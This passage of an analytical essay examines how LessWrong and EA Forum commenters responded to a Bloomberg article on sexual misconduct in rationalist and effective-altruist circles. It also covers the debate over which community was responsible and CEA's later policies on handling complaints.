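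Women disagreed with one another too. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment, wrote that she had never experienced anything close to sexual misconduct in the community. She said this might be because she wasn't young and attractive, but thought it more likely that the article was extremely biased. Someone replied that abusers tend to pick isolated or vulnerable people and can be charming to everyone else. Kosoy's experience is only one person's, so it is weak evidence about how common misconduct was, and it has no bearing on whether a particular man assaulted Pang.

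Another woman who does AI research found the comments horrifying. She said she had been abused in these communities, and that she had used LessWrong to read technical work on how AI models function but no longer wanted to visit the site. "This is how women get driven out of AI," she wrote. A commenter replied that it is appropriate to minimise things that "are in fact minimal", and that most of these cases had been dealt with before. The commenter did want someone to look into one new detail, the claim that the man at the dinner had followed Joseph home. But of all the replies, this one most resembles what Joseph says she heard from her peers.

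### A more sympathetic forum

An early commenter on the EA Forum's thread, which reached 139 comments, also expected a bad response, with "rationalizing, distancing, downvoting". Commenters there mixed sympathy with criticism of the article much more, often in the same comment. CatGoddess accused Huet of misleading readers about dates and bans, but also wrote that the assaults were bad however long ago they had happened, and that it was probably good for people to know about them. The commenter who objected to Huet's phrase about Gopalakrishnan's downvoted post found the article's central point plausible.

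Several people rejected the excuse that complaints hold back AI safety. One wrote that anyone in the field who commits sexual assault is harming AI safety and should leave for an ordinary job as soon as possible. Another argued that even someone who cared only about results should want predatory people out, because they probably aren't serious about doing good. The excuse had little support here, though it may have been common in private.

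Judging by the votes, readers could tell a correction from a dismissal. The long list of corrections by fenneko scored 181. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, dismissed the claim that one of the accused men could still recommend grants. His comment scored minus 30, and he agreed that it deserved the downvotes.

fenneko's comment was popular, but it also upset people. fenneko had concluded that the reported incidents didn't point to anything particularly bad about the community, aside from "humans are gonna human". A user called Morgan found this "incredibly trivializing". fenneko explained that "particularly bad" should have read "unusually bad", and compared the community to New York. The city's 433 murders are 433 too many even if the rate is normal for an American city, fenneko argued, but someone who wants to work in the theatre should still consider moving there.

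Morgan answered that a community isn't a city, and asked how the comment would read to a woman who had been assaulted. Ivy Mazzola said she was a victim of sexual assault herself and had reported men on the edges of effective altruism. She defended fenneko and thought it patronising to assume that women couldn't follow the argument.

Neither of them mentioned that New York's murder rate is known, whereas nobody had counted assaults in the scene Huet described. This weakens the comparison, because fenneko was reassuring people without a figure for the risk. Morgan was also right that the order matters. A comment that starts with the article's errors and turns to the women later will sound dismissive to many readers, even if every statement in it is correct. titotal made a similar point, urging people who criticised the coverage to say that they also wanted less misconduct, even if that seemed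 obvious.

fenneko seems to have taken some of this in. When a woman wrote that casual sexism in effective altruism had demoralised her, fenneko thanked her for speaking up under a comment that some had found unfriendly. As someone who mostly only read the forum, fenneko had been frustrated at not knowing whose work was safe to promote.

One commenter offered a more general explanation for the tone, saying that effective altruists like solving problems and that the first step is to get the facts right, so a correction that sounds cold may be a sign of concern. That probably describes some of the commenters, but it is less convincing when corrections never lead to a solution, and much of the discussion on both forums ended with corrections.

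### Who was missing from the threads

The commenters were self-selected and don't represent either community. Most readers wrote nothing, and a few people wrote at great length. Women who had left the scene were unlikely to be there, and the researcher who was put off LessWrong would be missing from the next thread. Some people also withheld their names out of fear. One used an anonymous account to criticise a fund because they were applying to it for money and feared the consequences.

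People who had seen nothing wrong also had a reason to stay quiet, since describing a good experience could look like an attempt to discredit the victims. So the threads show which responses were acceptable in public, but not how many people privately believed the women.

### Whose problem was it?

EA Forum users spent much of the discussion debating whether the article concerned them at all. One asked the moderators to pin a notice to the top of the thread saying that the article was mostly about rationalists and that effective altruists shouldn't have to do penance for other people's behaviour, but soon withdrew the request. Another, who identified as a rationalist, wrote that the rationalists could look after themselves and that the forum should concentrate on what had happened in EA spaces. Mazzola wanted people to attribute each problem to the right community, or even the right small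 part of one, to avoid punishing those who had handled things well.

There is a good case for this. Pang mainly blamed rationalist culture, and Dill's case involved CFAR. A commenter in touch with some of Huet's sources also thought most of the toxicity came from the rationalists, who gave people almost no way to report a problem.

In practice, though, the rationalist and effective altruist communities were hard to separate. Gopalakrishnan's account was about EA meetups, and the woman who told fenneko about casual sexism mixed only with effective altruists. A woman from outside the Bay Area described exploitation by high-status men in both communities and blamed the institutions rather than a few bad individuals. The two communities also had financial ties, since Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruism, had given MIRI millions of dollars.

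The bigger difficulty is that there was nobody to pass the problem to. While effective altruists were pointing to the rationalists, a LessWrong commenter called "this community" nebulous and said the website was very different from any of the groups that met in person, a distinction Vaniver also drew. Each of these statements is reasonable by itself, but a woman with a complaint who followed them would go from the EA Forum to LessWrong, and from there to parties and group houses with no one in charge.

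One person in Berkeley, who held no position in the local community, offered to hear people's worries and pass them on to anyone who could act, though this would help only if such a person existed.

### The history that nobody wrote

Habryka said one reason so little of this past is written down is that people avoid writing about old cases of abuse, because journalists may use their words against them.

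Huet's article gives him some support, since she would have had less to quote if the group had published nothing. The article's most damaging quotations about Dill came from a CFAR committee's email, and much of its passage on psychosis came from Taylor's posts.

Silence also does harm. It leaves newcomers not knowing whom to avoid, and it makes a community that has dealt with a case look much like one that has covered it up. Critics who objected that Huet left out the bans would also have had a far stronger case if they could have linked to a public record of them. Instead, they relied on old comments, an archived web page and what friends had told them.

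Habryka considered writing such a history himself, but he does not appear to have published it. Among the leading posts on his LessWrong profile in April 2024, the closest was *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy*, which, judging by its title, offers a theory rather than a record of cases. Brennan's 2025 study of high-demand groups was closer to such a history.

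### What the institutions did afterwards

CFAR, MIRI and LessWrong do not appear to have announced any changes because of the article. CFAR had apologized in 2018 and 2019, and Huet reported little about the organization that it hadn't already admitted.

CEA was doing much in response to such complaints, but almost all of that work had begun before Bloomberg's article. Catherine Low of the Community Health Team listed three inquiries in the EA Forum's thread on the article. One was the study of women's experiences that she and her colleagues had started in December 2022. The other two concerned the trustee who had acknowledged that one of the stories in TIME was about him. The board of CEA's parent charity had hired a law firm to investigate his behaviour and the team's response to it, and the team was reviewing its own handling of complaints. *Community Health & Special Projects*, the team's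 update from May 2023, says that reports about the trustee prompted the outside investigation and that the team might separate from CEA.

A clearer statement of policy came in April 2023, a month after Huet's article, and it bears directly on her claim that people shield useful men. It began in February, when lilly asked under the post by Low and colleagues whether an accused person's value to the movement affected how the team treated them. The team's website had described a healthy community as a means to having more impact.

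Low replied that for a serious offence such as assault, the value of someone's work made no difference, and the team would not want that person at CEA's events. The team had made about five exceptions in seven years and thousands of applications, either because the victim didn't want action or because the assault happened long ago and there was strong reason to think the person was no longer a risk. The team also changed the wording on its website.

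In cases of minor behaviour or unconfirmed rumours, the team might settle for talking to the person or changing the project if the people running an event or awarding a grant saw a lot of value in including them. When it was worried only about someone's behaviour in person, it generally didn't try to block their remote or intellectual work, including funding for their research. So by the team's own account, a person's usefulness could affect how it handled milder cases. A researcher who was unwelcome at conferences could also keep his grant, and with it some of the influence Huet's sources feared.

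These choices are defensible, especially when the evidence is a rumour. They are also much more specific than anything the rationalists had in place, and they resulted more from a forum user's persistence than from either magazine.

### What the women and Huet said later

Huet does not appear to have answered the forums' criticisms in public. Of the women in her article, Pang responded most fully, in comments on the EA Forum. Pang found LessWrong's response inappropriate because many users treated the claims as old news, and she wrote that parts of the scene regarded any attempt to speak up as malicious "cancellation". Other women in the article spoke only through the commenter who knew some of them.

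In a post on the EA Forum later in 2023, a woman who had talked to TIME thanked the forum's users for their thoughtful discussion, which she said had made the distressing experience of speaking to a reporter "more worth it". She wrote that she still loved parts of effective altruism and AI alignment research, and she discussed her own experience alongside other reports from Silicon Valley's startup and AI communities.

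Forum users were still sympathetic three years later. Fran's February 2026 post about how CEA had handled her complaint of sexual harassment reached a score of 683, more than three times that of the 2023 announcement by Low and colleagues. Her case is unconnected to Huet's article. After Fran was raped outside work, a colleague wrote and circulated a document that at least 11 people eventually received. Two independent legal reviews and a settlement followed. CEA apologised publicly and said that she should never have had to carry the burden of getting it to act.
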